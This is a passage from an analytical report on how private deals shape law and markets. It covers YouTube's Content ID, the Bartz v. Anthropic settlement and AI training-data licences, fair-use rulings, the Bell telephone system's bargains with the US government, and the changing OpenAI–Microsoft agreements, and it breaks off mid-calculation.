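YouTube still runs Content ID, more than a decade after the Viacom dispute ended. Its rules also apply to people who had no part in designing it, including uploaders and copyright owners too small to qualify for access. Meta and TikTok have since built similar systems, and YouTube has extended its own approach to AI imitations of real people. In August 2026 it put claims over AI likenesses in the same menu as Content ID claims (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). On 4 December it announced a tool that detects AI imitations of singers' voices, and *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) presented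 Content ID as the model. In both cases the people imitated can have a video removed but cannot claim its revenue.

On the third test, European law now requires something close to Content ID, while American law still doesn't require a filter. If YouTube abandoned the system, copyright owners would lose a large income and YouTube would probably face new lawsuits. Europe's version may be even harder to undo. The Commission began to review the directive in May 2026, but Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Copyright* that the Commission would rather draft a separate measure on questions such as generative AI than reopen a directive that was so hard to pass.

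## Payment for AI training data

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books without permission. The $1.5 billion settlement covered past copying but left open whether an AI developer needs permission to train on a book. Developers are buying permission anyway, often from news publishers and record companies, and courts may come to treat those purchases as evidence that other developers have to pay.

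### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books, and it had also downloaded millions of files from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use because it was transformative, meaning that it put the books to a new purpose. He ruled that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a general-purpose library was not.

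The authors had lost on training, but Alsup let them pursue the downloads on behalf of other copyright owners. Besides the usual minimum of $750 for a registered work, the law allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and owners need not prove any loss. For the 482,460 works that the settlement eventually covered, the lowest and highest totals were

482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million

482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion.

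Anthropic could not safely go to trial with a range like that. The authors also faced a risk, because Anthropic had asked an appeals court to overturn the decision that let them sue as a class. The two sides signed outline terms in August 2025.

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion in four instalments, none of which can be returned to it. It would have paid another $3,000 for each work on the list beyond 500,000. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs, four times the usual minimum. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of the list, while 350 had validly opted out.

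The judge also cut the lawyers' fees, from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces an estimate by the novelist Courtney Milan of what this leaves for each claimed work:

($1,500 million − $122.5 million) ÷ 440,490 ≈ $3,127.

An author whose publishing contract is still in force normally splits the payment equally with the publisher. Payment may take a while because two groups of lawyers appealed over fees in August 2026, and a class member filed a broader appeal at the end of that month.

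Only books with a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration qualified for payment. This rule excluded many authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded. They receive no money but keep their right to sue.

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate collections, and all copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment unless it is legally required to keep them. It may keep its scans of printed books. It does not have to delete or retrain any model. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the pirate collections was in the training data of its commercially released models.

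### What the settlement leaves undecided

In return, the owners gave up their claims over past downloading, scanning, storage and training involving the listed works. They kept any claims over model outputs, such as a passage that reproduces a book, and over conduct after 25 August 2025. The agreement expressly gives Anthropic no licence to train on any copyrighted work. Under the rejected Google Books settlement, by contrast, Google would have bought rights over future uses.

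If Anthropic trains a new model on a listed book, it has to rely on fair use again, as its competitors do. Alsup's ruling on training will help, but it does not bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling and give a clearer answer about training.

The settlement has not made $3,000 a standard price for books either. National Law Review concluded that it does not establish a universal price for AI training. The figure reflects facts that most training disputes lack: pirated copies, registered books and a class that might have fallen apart on appeal. Owners who think they have a stronger position are asking for much more. In January 2026, music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs and put the possible damages above $3 billion, based on the maximum of $150,000 per song. At $3,000 per song,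 the total would be about $60 million. About 100 authors and publishers who left the Bartz settlement have also filed their own suits.

These are demands, and no court has yet awarded such sums for training data. The $3,000 may still affect negotiations, because a judge has called it fair and lawyers on both sides of similar cases know the number.

### Licences for news, books and music

Licences pay for future use of training data, whereas the settlement paid for past use. Many licences are confidential, so nobody can count them accurately. Lemley and Noti-Victor cite a list of deals up to July 2024, most of them with OpenAI, though Microsoft, Google and Meta also appear. The parties usually disclose little, as several of the better-known agreements since 2023 show.

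| Owner and developer | Date | What the licence covers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI | July 2023 | Part of the agency's text archive, in exchange partly for access to OpenAI's technology | Undisclosed |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Current and archived articles, for use in answers and to improve products | Reportedly over $250 million in five years, partly in credits |
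| HarperCollins and a developer, reportedly Microsoft | November 2024 | Training on selected non-fiction for three years, if the author agrees | $5,000 per title, shared equally with the author |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | Summaries and extracts in Amazon's products, and training of its models | Reportedly $20–25 million a year |
| Universal and Udio | October 2025 | Recordings and songs for a new subscription service, with a settlement of Universal's lawsuit | Undisclosed |
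| Warner and Suno | November 2025 | Licensed models to replace the existing ones, with a settlement of Warner's lawsuit | Undisclosed |

Most companies announce how the content will be used but not the price. The HarperCollins price became public because the publisher had to offer the terms to individual authors. It is $5,000 for three years, one of the few prices for training rights alone, and it is higher than the Bartz payment, which bought no future rights.

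The music agreements change products as well as paying copyright owners. Suno and Udio turn a short written description into a finished song. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued both in June 2024 for copying recordings to train their models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made and agreed to rebuild its service so that songs stay inside it. Suno agreed to retire its existing models once licensed ones were ready and to reserve downloads for paying customers. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno at the end of 2025.

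Neither the users of Suno and Udio nor most of the artists on the recordings took part in these negotiations. The labels said artists could choose whether to let the services use their voices and names, but did not publish a formula for sharing the money.

Music is unusually easy to license because a developer can get most popular recordings from three companies, though any one of them can leave a large gap by refusing. Rights in books are much more scattered. When Meta looked into licensing books, it learned that publishers generally did not hold the right to license them for training, because authors had kept it.

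A company can also sell licences to one developer while suing another. The New York Times licenses its work to Amazon and has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft since December 2023. It can now cite Amazon's payments to support its argument that the defendants' copying cost it income.

### How paying creates a duty to pay

That argument depends on the fourth fair use factor, market harm. The most obvious harm is lost sales, but AI models rarely produce something close enough to a particular book or article to replace it. Owners therefore rely on another loss, the fee the copier would have paid for permission.

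The leading case is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1994. Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles for their files. To keep the trial manageable, the parties focused on one randomly chosen researcher, who had copied eight articles from a single journal. Publishers sold few individual articles, so lost sales were hard to show. But the Copyright Clearance Center already sold companies licences to photocopy, and two of the three judges counted the lost licence fees against Texaco.

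One objection is that counting lost fees is circular. An owner can always say that an unpaid copier should have paid, so if lost fees always count, the fourth factor favours the owner in every case. The majority tried to avoid this by counting only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The dissenting judge thought the reasoning was still circular, because companies would buy photocopying licences on a large scale only if courts first rejected their claim to fair use.

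The law professor James Gibson described the wider process in a 2007 article, *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*. He called it doctrinal feedback. Applied to licences, it works like this:

1. The law is unclear, and the penalty for guessing wrong is much larger than the cost of permission.
2. Cautious companies buy permission even when they would probably win in court.
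3. Their payments create a market in which owners regularly sell permission.
4. In a later case, an owner cites that market as proof that unpaid copying causes a loss.
5. If the court agrees, fair use becomes narrower, the next company has more reason to pay, and the process starts again.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a film-maker wants to show a painting in the background of a scene, and a licence costs $1,000. Without a licence, the film-maker would have a 95 per cent chance of winning a lawsuit but would lose $200,000 after a defeat, so the expected loss is 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000. Buying the licence is sensible even though the law probably doesn't require it. If many film-makers do the same, the chance of losing will rise above 5 per cent.

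Courts have partly broken this loop for transformative uses. In 2006 the same appeals court considered a book about the Grateful Dead that reproduced seven concert posters at a small size. The publisher had tried to buy permission and printed the posters anyway when talks failed. The court allowed this, holding that a publisher's willingness to pay for images did not prove that it had to pay. Owners cannot close off a new kind of use just by offering licences for it.

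So the effect of AI licences depends heavily on whether training is transformative. If it is, the 2006 case is the better guide, and the licences should count for little. If training is more like office photocopying, *Texaco* is closer, and they may count for a lot.

### What courts have done with the licensing market

Both June 2025 rulings on books treated training as transformative and gave no weight to lost training fees. In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to that market. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. He rejected the claim for lost fees as circular.

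Chhabria still gave owners another way to win, because he thought that AI could flood the market with competing books and that in many cases this harm would defeat fair use. The authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of it. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write produces more competing writers. Under Chhabria's approach, an owner needs evidence about sales but not a licensing market. The case before him continues on a narrower point. In March 2026 he let the authors add a claim that Meta shared pirated books with other people while downloading them.

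The US Copyright Office took a position closer to *Texaco* in a May 2025 report. It thought that some training would be fair use and some would not. Under the fourth factor, it said, training without a licence should count against developers if they can license the material they need, but not if the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. The report does not bind courts, but under its approach every new licence could weaken the position of developers who have not signed one.

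A third court did accept the argument, in a case about a different kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points in court decisions. A start-up called Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search tool. Thomson Reuters would not license its content to a competitor, so Ross trained its system on memos that a contractor had written partly from the headnotes. In the Third Circuit (2026) transcript of the appeal hearing, Ross's lawyer said that each memo combined a question adapted from a headnote with six answers, some right and some wrong, and that the system learned to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

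The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled against Ross in February 2025. He held that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever trained its own tools on the headnotes, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Sag (2025) criticized this reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, but thought the finding on market harm might be reasonable because Ross meant to replace Westlaw.

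At the appeal hearing, one judge asked about the training market. Ross's lawyer replied that none existed, since Ross was the only company that had used headnotes for AI. The lawyer argued that it would be circular for a company to invent a use and then lose because it had not paid for it. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

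Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026), who speaks for a group of copyright owners, argues that it should worry companies being sued over generative AI (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance (2026) argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court did fair use a disservice. The broadest reading, that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging, would decide most of the pending cases, but there is good reason to doubt it. The judges stressed that this was not a case about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross also built a direct competitor, whereas a general chatbot does not replace any one novel. The decision binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and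 the Virgin Islands, while most of the large cases are in California and New York. More than a month after the decision, Williams (2026) still described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

### Paying in order to make rivals pay

In Gibson's account, companies pay because they are afraid of losing in court. Lemley and Noti-Victor point out that AI developers are defending dozens of lawsuits in which the absence of a licensing market would help them, yet they are creating such a market by signing licences with copyright owners who have not sued. No such market existed when the first suits began in 2022. Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that some developers also pay because a duty to pay would hurt their competitors more, which they call anticompetitive acquiescence. OpenAI and a few others have already trained models without paying, but a company that starts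 later may have to pay before it trains anything.

An invented example shows how this could be profitable. An established AI company makes $1,000 million a year if it has a market to itself and $600 million if a newcomer enters. The newcomer would make $50 million a year. A full set of training licences costs either company $80 million a year, and the established company would be certain to win in court if it refused to pay.

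If the established company fights and wins, neither company pays, the newcomer enters, and the established company makes $600 million. If it instead buys the licences and courts then expect everyone to buy them, the newcomer would have to spend $80 million to make $50 million, so it stays out. The established company then makes 1,000 − 80 = $920 million, $320 million more than it would have made by winning.

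The plan can fail, because a court may let the newcomer train without paying. The established company would then have both a rival and a licence bill, and would make 600 − 80 = $520 million. If *q* is the probability that its purchase forces the newcomer to pay, its expected profit from buying is

920*q* + 520(1 − *q*) = 520 + 400*q* (in millions of dollars).

This is more than 600 whenever *q* is above 0.2, so with these figures a company certain to win in court should still pay if there is more than a one-in-five chance that its payment will bind its rival. The result holds only if the fee is large enough to keep the newcomer out. If the newcomer expected to make $100 million, it would pay the $80 million and enter, and the established company would have wasted its money.

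The known fees look too small to deter a serious competitor. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while the largest news licence in the table is about $50 million a year. Such fees are a greater obstacle to a university or a small start-up. The obstacle would be far larger for everyone if courts required permission for all training data, since one model may learn from billions of works.

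### Other reasons to pay

Lemley and Noti-Victor doubt that developers are buying licences only for certainty, the simplest alternative explanation, because a few licences do little to reduce the risk from the remaining lawsuits and may increase it. But a large news company has registered articles, good lawyers and money for a long case, so it can make sense for a developer to pay that company and fight other owners.

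Many licences also cover things that fair use cannot provide. Fair use may allow a developer to train on an article it can already read, but it does not oblige a publisher to give access to paywalled articles or supply clean, well-labelled files. Chatbots also need new articles to answer questions about current news, which Meta's AI assistant gets through agreements made in December 2025 with CNN, Fox News, Le Monde and others. The Amazon agreement also covers the display of extracts, which is legally riskier than training. A court that treated the whole price of such a deal as a fee for training would overstate the market for training licences.

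Creators object to the premise that these fees are avoidable. If training without permission is infringement, a developer that pays is obeying the law, and the developer that copied first gained the unfair advantage. Creators can also answer the charge of circularity by arguing that no market for training licences existed in 2022 partly because developers had taken the works without asking. A rule that ignores lost fees until such a market exists would reward developers for doing so. Lemley has an interest on the developers' side. The article discloses that he represents the AI developer Stability AI in one of the pending cases and used to represent Meta.

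The companies' behaviour is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan to make rivals pay. A developer with that aim would gain by publishing its price and conceding in court that a market exists, but OpenAI keeps most of its prices confidential and argues that training is fair use. The theory is more convincing as an account of the deals' effects than of the companies' intentions. Even if a company buys a licence only for access to news, litigants in other cases can cite it as proof of a market for training, and Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that the problem is sometimes less a settlement itself than how courts later use it.

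### Proposals for a shared licence

Lemley and Noti-Victor would mainly change how courts treat private deals. They want courts to look harder at a settlement's effect on competition, companies to disclose more of the terms of their deals, and judges to weaken or abandon doctrines that infer the law from what others have agreed to pay. Developers could then keep buying access to news without making training more expensive for everyone else. This would stop private deals from feeding back into the law, but it would do nothing for creators who believe that training without payment is wrong.

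Other proposals would make payment general but simpler. One is Really Simple Licensing, a standard licence that any website can adopt. A group of publishers and technology companies launched it in September 2025, with Reddit and Yahoo among its supporters. A site adds machine-readable terms to the file that sets out which pages automated visitors may read. It can ask for credit, a subscription, or a fee each time an AI system collects a page or uses it in an answer. The terms are cheap to adopt, but a developer can ignore them unless the site also blocks the developer's software or a court enforces the terms.

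Collective licences, such as ASCAP's for songs, are an older way to pay copyright owners. The Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licences were central to the *Texaco* ruling, has added some internal uses of AI to the licence it sells to companies. In 2025 the Copyright Office preferred to let the licensing market develop without government intervention. For particular kinds of work where licensing failed, it suggested extended collective licensing, which lets an organisation representing many owners also license other owners' works unless those owners opt out.

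In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work to which they had lawful access, and copyright owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue once they began selling a product, and a central body would collect and distribute the money. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception allowing training without payment.

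A charge based on revenue would reduce the barrier to newcomers. At a rate of 1 per cent, for example, a company with revenue of $10 billion would pay $100 million and one with revenue of $5 million would pay $50,000. A flat fee of $80 million would be less than the first company's charge, but the second company could not afford it.

Dividing the money would be harder. If developers paid $1 billion a year for a model trained on ten billion works, an equal share would be ten cents per work each year. The collecting body could pay more for works that contributed more to the model, but there is no agreed way to measure a work's contribution. Creators who object to AI training at any price would lose the right to refuse. A compulsory licence would also require developers to pay while courts are still deciding whether existing law requires it. That may be a good bargain for both sides, but legislators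 would be choosing it before anyone knew which side was giving up a stronger legal position.

Congress could make such a licence narrower by copying the condition it attached to songs in 1909. Owners could still refuse all AI developers, but once they licensed one, they would have to offer the rest similar terms. This would make it harder for a large developer to buy an advantage through exclusive deals. That condition alone would not make the terms affordable, so the fee would have to depend on the licensee's size. Somebody other than Congress would also need the power to revise the fee, as the two-cent song royalty showed.

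### The four tests

The Bartz settlement does poorly on the tests so far. Its last instalment is due in 2027 and its release covers conduct only through August 2025, so little in it could outlast its parties. Other copyright owners know its price but are asking for different amounts. Its terms bind nobody outside the case, and no court or legislature has taken them up. Its main effect on other developers is to warn them about pirated copies, though the underlying ruling matters more for that than the settlement does.

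The licences already affect people who did not sign them, such as users of Suno and Udio, who have lost features, and authors whose publishers now ask whether they want to be included. But the licences are too recent to have outlived their first terms. If developers keep paying for training data at renewal, even after winning some of the lawsuits, the licences probably buy more than legal protection. If they keep paying only for live news, training will have been a minor part of the bargain.

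Courts disagree on the third test. Judge Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data, Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to, and the Copyright Office did not fully agree with either side. An appeals court ruling in one of the large California or New York cases would matter more than new contracts. If the appeals court counted harm to that market, each existing licence would become evidence against every developer that had not signed one.

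Leaving a licensing deal is harder in some industries than in others. A developer that drops a news licence loses access to current articles but can still train on older text if fair use protects it. A music service that has retired its old models and rebuilt itself around licensed recordings would find it much harder to leave, because the record companies could withdraw their recordings and resume their lawsuits.

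## The Bell telephone system's bargains with the US government

Licences for AI training data are too new to show how private agreements change over time, but the American telephone system provides a complete example. From 1913 to 1984, a series of bargains with the US government shaped how American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) ran most of the country's telephones. AT&T's long-distance lines and the many local telephone companies it controlled made up the Bell System.

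### Rival networks that did not connect

Bell's most important patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and more than 3,000 independent companies had entered the business by the early 1900s. By 1907 the independents had about half of the country's telephones. *Unnatural Monopoly* (Thierer, 1994) reports that Bell's average return on investment fell from 46 per cent in the late 1800s to 8 per cent in 1906.

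Rival telephone systems in the same town usually did not connect, so subscribers to one could not call subscribers to the other. Businesses often paid for both. In Louisville, Kentucky, 31 per cent of business subscribers had both services in 1910, compared with 10 per cent of households, according to Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997).

Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, thought one company should run a single system in which every subscriber could reach every other. He called this "universal service". He bought many independent companies, and in 1909 AT&T bought a large stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company. Vail also dropped AT&T's long-standing opposition to regulation. Regulators would limit the company's prices, but they could also protect it from competitors. Vail told shareholders in 1910 that the country could not have both effective competition and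 regulation.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

By 1913 the Justice Department had brought an antitrust case against Bell in the Pacific Northwest and had made clear that its planned mergers in Ohio would break the law. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, wanted the government to own the long-distance lines. On 19 December an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the Attorney General a letter with three promises:

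- AT&T would sell its stake in Western Union.
- It would let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines.
- It would stop buying companies that competed with it. In practice, this came to mean that it needed the government's approval.

The letter was voluntary, like the White House AI accord of September 2026, but the Justice Department could go back to court if AT&T broke its commitment. President Wilson told his Attorney General that it was "very gratifying" to see the company adjust to "the conditions of competition" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

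The promise to connect was worth little. It covered only calls between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and Mueller estimates that 95 per cent of calls went to nearer places. An independent company had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge. The call had to travel the rest of the way on Bell's wires, and Bell's subscribers could not call the independent's subscribers. When the head of an independent company in Buffalo asked for two-way service in 1914, AT&T refused, and a complaint to the Justice Department achieved nothing.

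### How the limit on purchases gave way

The third promise mattered more, because it suspended hundreds of negotiations at a time when 1,864 places had competing telephone systems. But in September 1914 the Justice Department let AT&T buy its rival in Spokane, Washington, and in 1917 it accepted a general rule, proposed by the independent companies, that Bell could take over a competitor if it gave up as many telephones elsewhere. In western New York, for example, Bell took Buffalo, and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Each side kept roughly as many telephones as before, but customers in those cities could no longer choose between companies.

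Many customers wanted a single system anyway. In 1915 Los Angeles voted 63,194 to 14,921 in favor of making the city's two telephone companies connect. But the city's engineer had estimated that handling calls between them would cost $500,000 to $600,000 a year, about a third of their combined revenue, and had recommended a merger. The city then refused to renew Bell's franchise unless the companies merged, which they did in 1917.

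State regulators also kept new competitors out. In 1912, the year before Kingsbury's letter, a company applied to serve the village of New Washington, Ohio, at lower prices than the existing company. The village government supported the application, but the state commission rejected it because its policy was to have one well-regulated company in each place.

The federal government took over the whole telephone system in the summer of 1918 as a war measure and ran it for a year. Burleson, now in charge, encouraged rival companies to merge and introduced uniform long-distance rates based on average costs, so city callers subsidised rural ones.

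The Willis-Graham Act of June 1921 removed what was left of the limit on purchases (U.S. Congress, 1921). It exempted a merger from any federal law against it if the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal regulator of telephones, found that the merger would benefit customers and the public. The commission approved 271 of the 274 requests it received by 1934, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Bell's share of the country's telephones rose from about 55 per cent in 1913 to 64 per cent in 1921 and 83 per cent in 1939.

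The Communications Act of 1934 moved federal telephone regulation to a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which could refuse permission for new interstate lines. The act also kept the exemption for mergers, and the copy posted by DINF (1997) still has the 1921 wording.

Mueller finds no sign in the records of Congress that the 1934 Act gave AT&T a monopoly in return for putting a telephone in every home, as a popular account holds. The records contain nothing about how many households had telephones. Large subsidies for local service came only after 1965, when at least 85 per cent of households already had a telephone. AT&T and its regulators started to describe the system as a promise of affordable service in the 1970s, when they had to defend it against new competitors.

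### Did the letter cause the monopoly?

Thierer calls the letter the "beginning of the end for telephone competition", arguing that the exchanges of territory turned rivals into separate local monopolies and that the right to use Bell's long-distance lines removed the independents' reason to build their own. Thierer gives even more weight to the price regulation that followed. Mueller thinks the letter was only "a brief pause on the road to regulated monopoly", because customers and officials had already turned against rival systems. Janson and Yoo (2013) argue in *The Wires Go to War* that the letter did slow Bell's purchases for at least three years, and that Burleson's takeover was a major cause of the monopoly.

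Mueller's count of cities of more than 5,000 people that had two competing telephone systems helps to choose between them. The 1914 figure dates from about two weeks after the letter.

| 1 January | 1904 | 1910 | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with competing systems | 483 | 443 | 310 | 293 | 277 | 261 | 179 | 147 |

The number had fallen by 190 from its peak before the letter could have had any effect. It then fell by only 16 a year in 1914 and 1915, though the equal drops suggest that some of the figures are estimates. In 1916, well before the government takeover, it fell by 82. This pattern fits Mueller's description of a pause and Janson and Yoo's claim that the letter slowed consolidation. The slowdown probably began earlier, though, because the Attorney General had asked AT&T in August 1912 to put off its purchases, and AT&T had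 agreed.

The takeover seems to have sped up the process. The number of places of any size with competing telephone systems fell from 1,864 at the time of the letter to about 1,450 in January 1918, and to about 1,000 soon after the war. But exchanges of territory had only just become generally accepted when the takeover began, so some of the 1918 mergers might have happened without Burleson.

Thierer's argument about long-distance lines is the weakest part of the case against the letter, since Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent used the connection terms. The argument about exchanges of territory is stronger, but those exchanges depended on how officials later interpreted the promise. The independents still had about 45 per cent of the country's telephones in 1913, and the government could have enforced the ban, but it had little reason to when the companies and many of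 their customers wanted mergers.

Some customers lost out when competing telephone systems merged. The Postal Telegraph company told Buffalo's council that the merger there would triple its telephone bill, and Mueller thinks the smallest users probably paid more too. Businesses that had been paying for two subscriptions gained the most, and they were among the best organised supporters of a single system.

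### The 1956 decree

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment-making subsidiary, arguing that Bell had shut other manufacturers out of the market. A consent decree ended the case in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications and license all its existing patents without royalties. Like the 1941 music decrees, this settlement left a dominant organisation whole but controlled how it dealt with others.

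Bell's patents covered much more than telephones, as its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor in 1947. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses citations of Bell's patents to measure later invention, over five years according to a reader's summary on AcaWiki. The paper compares these patents with non-Bell patents that matched them exactly on chosen characteristics. A boom in electronics that raised citations of both groups equally would therefore not count as an effect of the decree.

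Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the decree increased later invention building on Bell's patents by 17 per cent. They measured this by comparing citations to Bell's patents with citations to matched patents. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. In the version published in 2020, they found that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications.

The most likely reason is that an inventor with a free licence still had few customers for telephone equipment, because Bell's local companies bought most of theirs from Western Electric. In other industries the inventor could sell to anyone, and the decree kept Bell from competing there. The 17 per cent is best read as the effect of the whole decree, because free patents might have led to less invention if Bell had been able to enter the same markets. Citations are also an imperfect measure, since they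 show that somebody built on a patent but not how useful the result was.

### The break-up

Competition returned first in long-distance service. Microwave radio let competitors carry calls without copying AT&T's huge network of landlines, as American Heritage explains. In 1959 the FCC allowed companies to build private microwave links, and a new company, MCI, later used the technology to sell long-distance service to others.

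By then many people benefited from the monopoly. Regulators charged part of the cost of local networks to long-distance callers, and from 1970 their formula in effect counted each minute of interstate calling three times. By Mueller's figures, the average household's monthly charge fell from $14.70 in 1965 to $8.60 in 1980, in 1980 dollars. MCI did not have to bear a similar share of local costs, so it could undercut AT&T. AT&T and many regulators then argued that competition would make local service unaffordable.

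The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, and the two sides settled in January 1982, a year after the trial began. AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, which became part of seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and could now enter other industries such as computing. The settlement treated local service as a monopoly that would continue under regulation. The lawyer Peter Huber argued in 1993 that this was a mistake and that the local monopoly was already finished.

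### The four tests

The Kingsbury Commitment does badly on the tests. AT&T sold its Western Union stake, but few companies wanted the connections it offered, and Congress removed the limit on its purchases less than eight years later.

The regulated monopoly passes all four tests, though it rested on several bargains rather than one. It outlasted Vail, who died in 1920, by more than sixty years. It applied to people who had agreed to nothing, including the would-be competitor in New Washington. Congress adopted it in 1921 and 1934. By the 1970s, leaving it meant finding another way to pay for cheap local service, and the Justice Department needed more than seven years of litigation to get AT&T to agree to a break-up.

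The 1956 decree passes the first two tests. Its limits on Bell's business lasted until the 1982 settlement replaced them, and its patent licences helped inventors who had no part in the case. But neither Congress nor the courts made free licensing a general rule for dominant companies. The last test hardly applies to the licences, because AT&T could not withdraw them. US patents then lasted 17 years, so by 1973 all the patents the decree had opened had expired, and anyone could use the inventions.

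## OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft and with two state attorneys general

The 1956 decree kept AT&T out of other industries for 26 years, but OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the main terms of their partnership in October 2025 and again six months later. Those terms determine who can sell OpenAI's models, whose computers run them and who shares the income. In October 2025 OpenAI also accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California that determine who inside OpenAI can stop the release of a dangerous model.

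### What Microsoft got for its money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, when OpenAI was in effect a research lab short of capital and computing power, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026). In 2020 Microsoft obtained exclusive access to GPT-3, an early large language model. By October 2025 it had invested a total of more than $13 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

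Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI publicly defined as a system that could do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a person. OpenAI had promised that its nonprofit would govern any such technology. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the exclusion left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that served humanity best. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who criticised the restructuring.

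The exception also gave OpenAI bargaining power, because OpenAI alone could decide that AGI had arrived. That decision could have ended Microsoft's access to future models, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The definition of AGI was also open to argument. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who traced the clause's history, describes another version that depended on $100 billion in profits. A company could meet that test with a popular product well short of human ability, or fail it with a more capable product that lost money.

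### From OpenAI's decision to an expert panel

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The agreement also reduced the declaration's effects, because Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner. A verified declaration would end only OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, and PPC Land reports that this access would end in 2030 anyway.

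Microsoft could now develop AGI itself or with other partners. The agreement limited how much computing power it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, but OpenAI described the limits as far above what leading models needed at the time.

On 27 February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's customers, concluded that the AGI clause had been removed. The announcement did not mention the expert panel or the research methods, and the companies have not published the contract, so the panel may still have a small role in it.

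| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Excluded AGI | Models and products through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Cloud services | Microsoft had first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts | First refusal ended, but OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion more from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud, normally starting with Azure |
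| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same share until the panel verified AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, subject to the panel | Payments no longer depend on it |

The share is 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Suppose that OpenAI earned $50 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. It would owe Microsoft

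0.20 × $50 billion × 4 = $40 billion.

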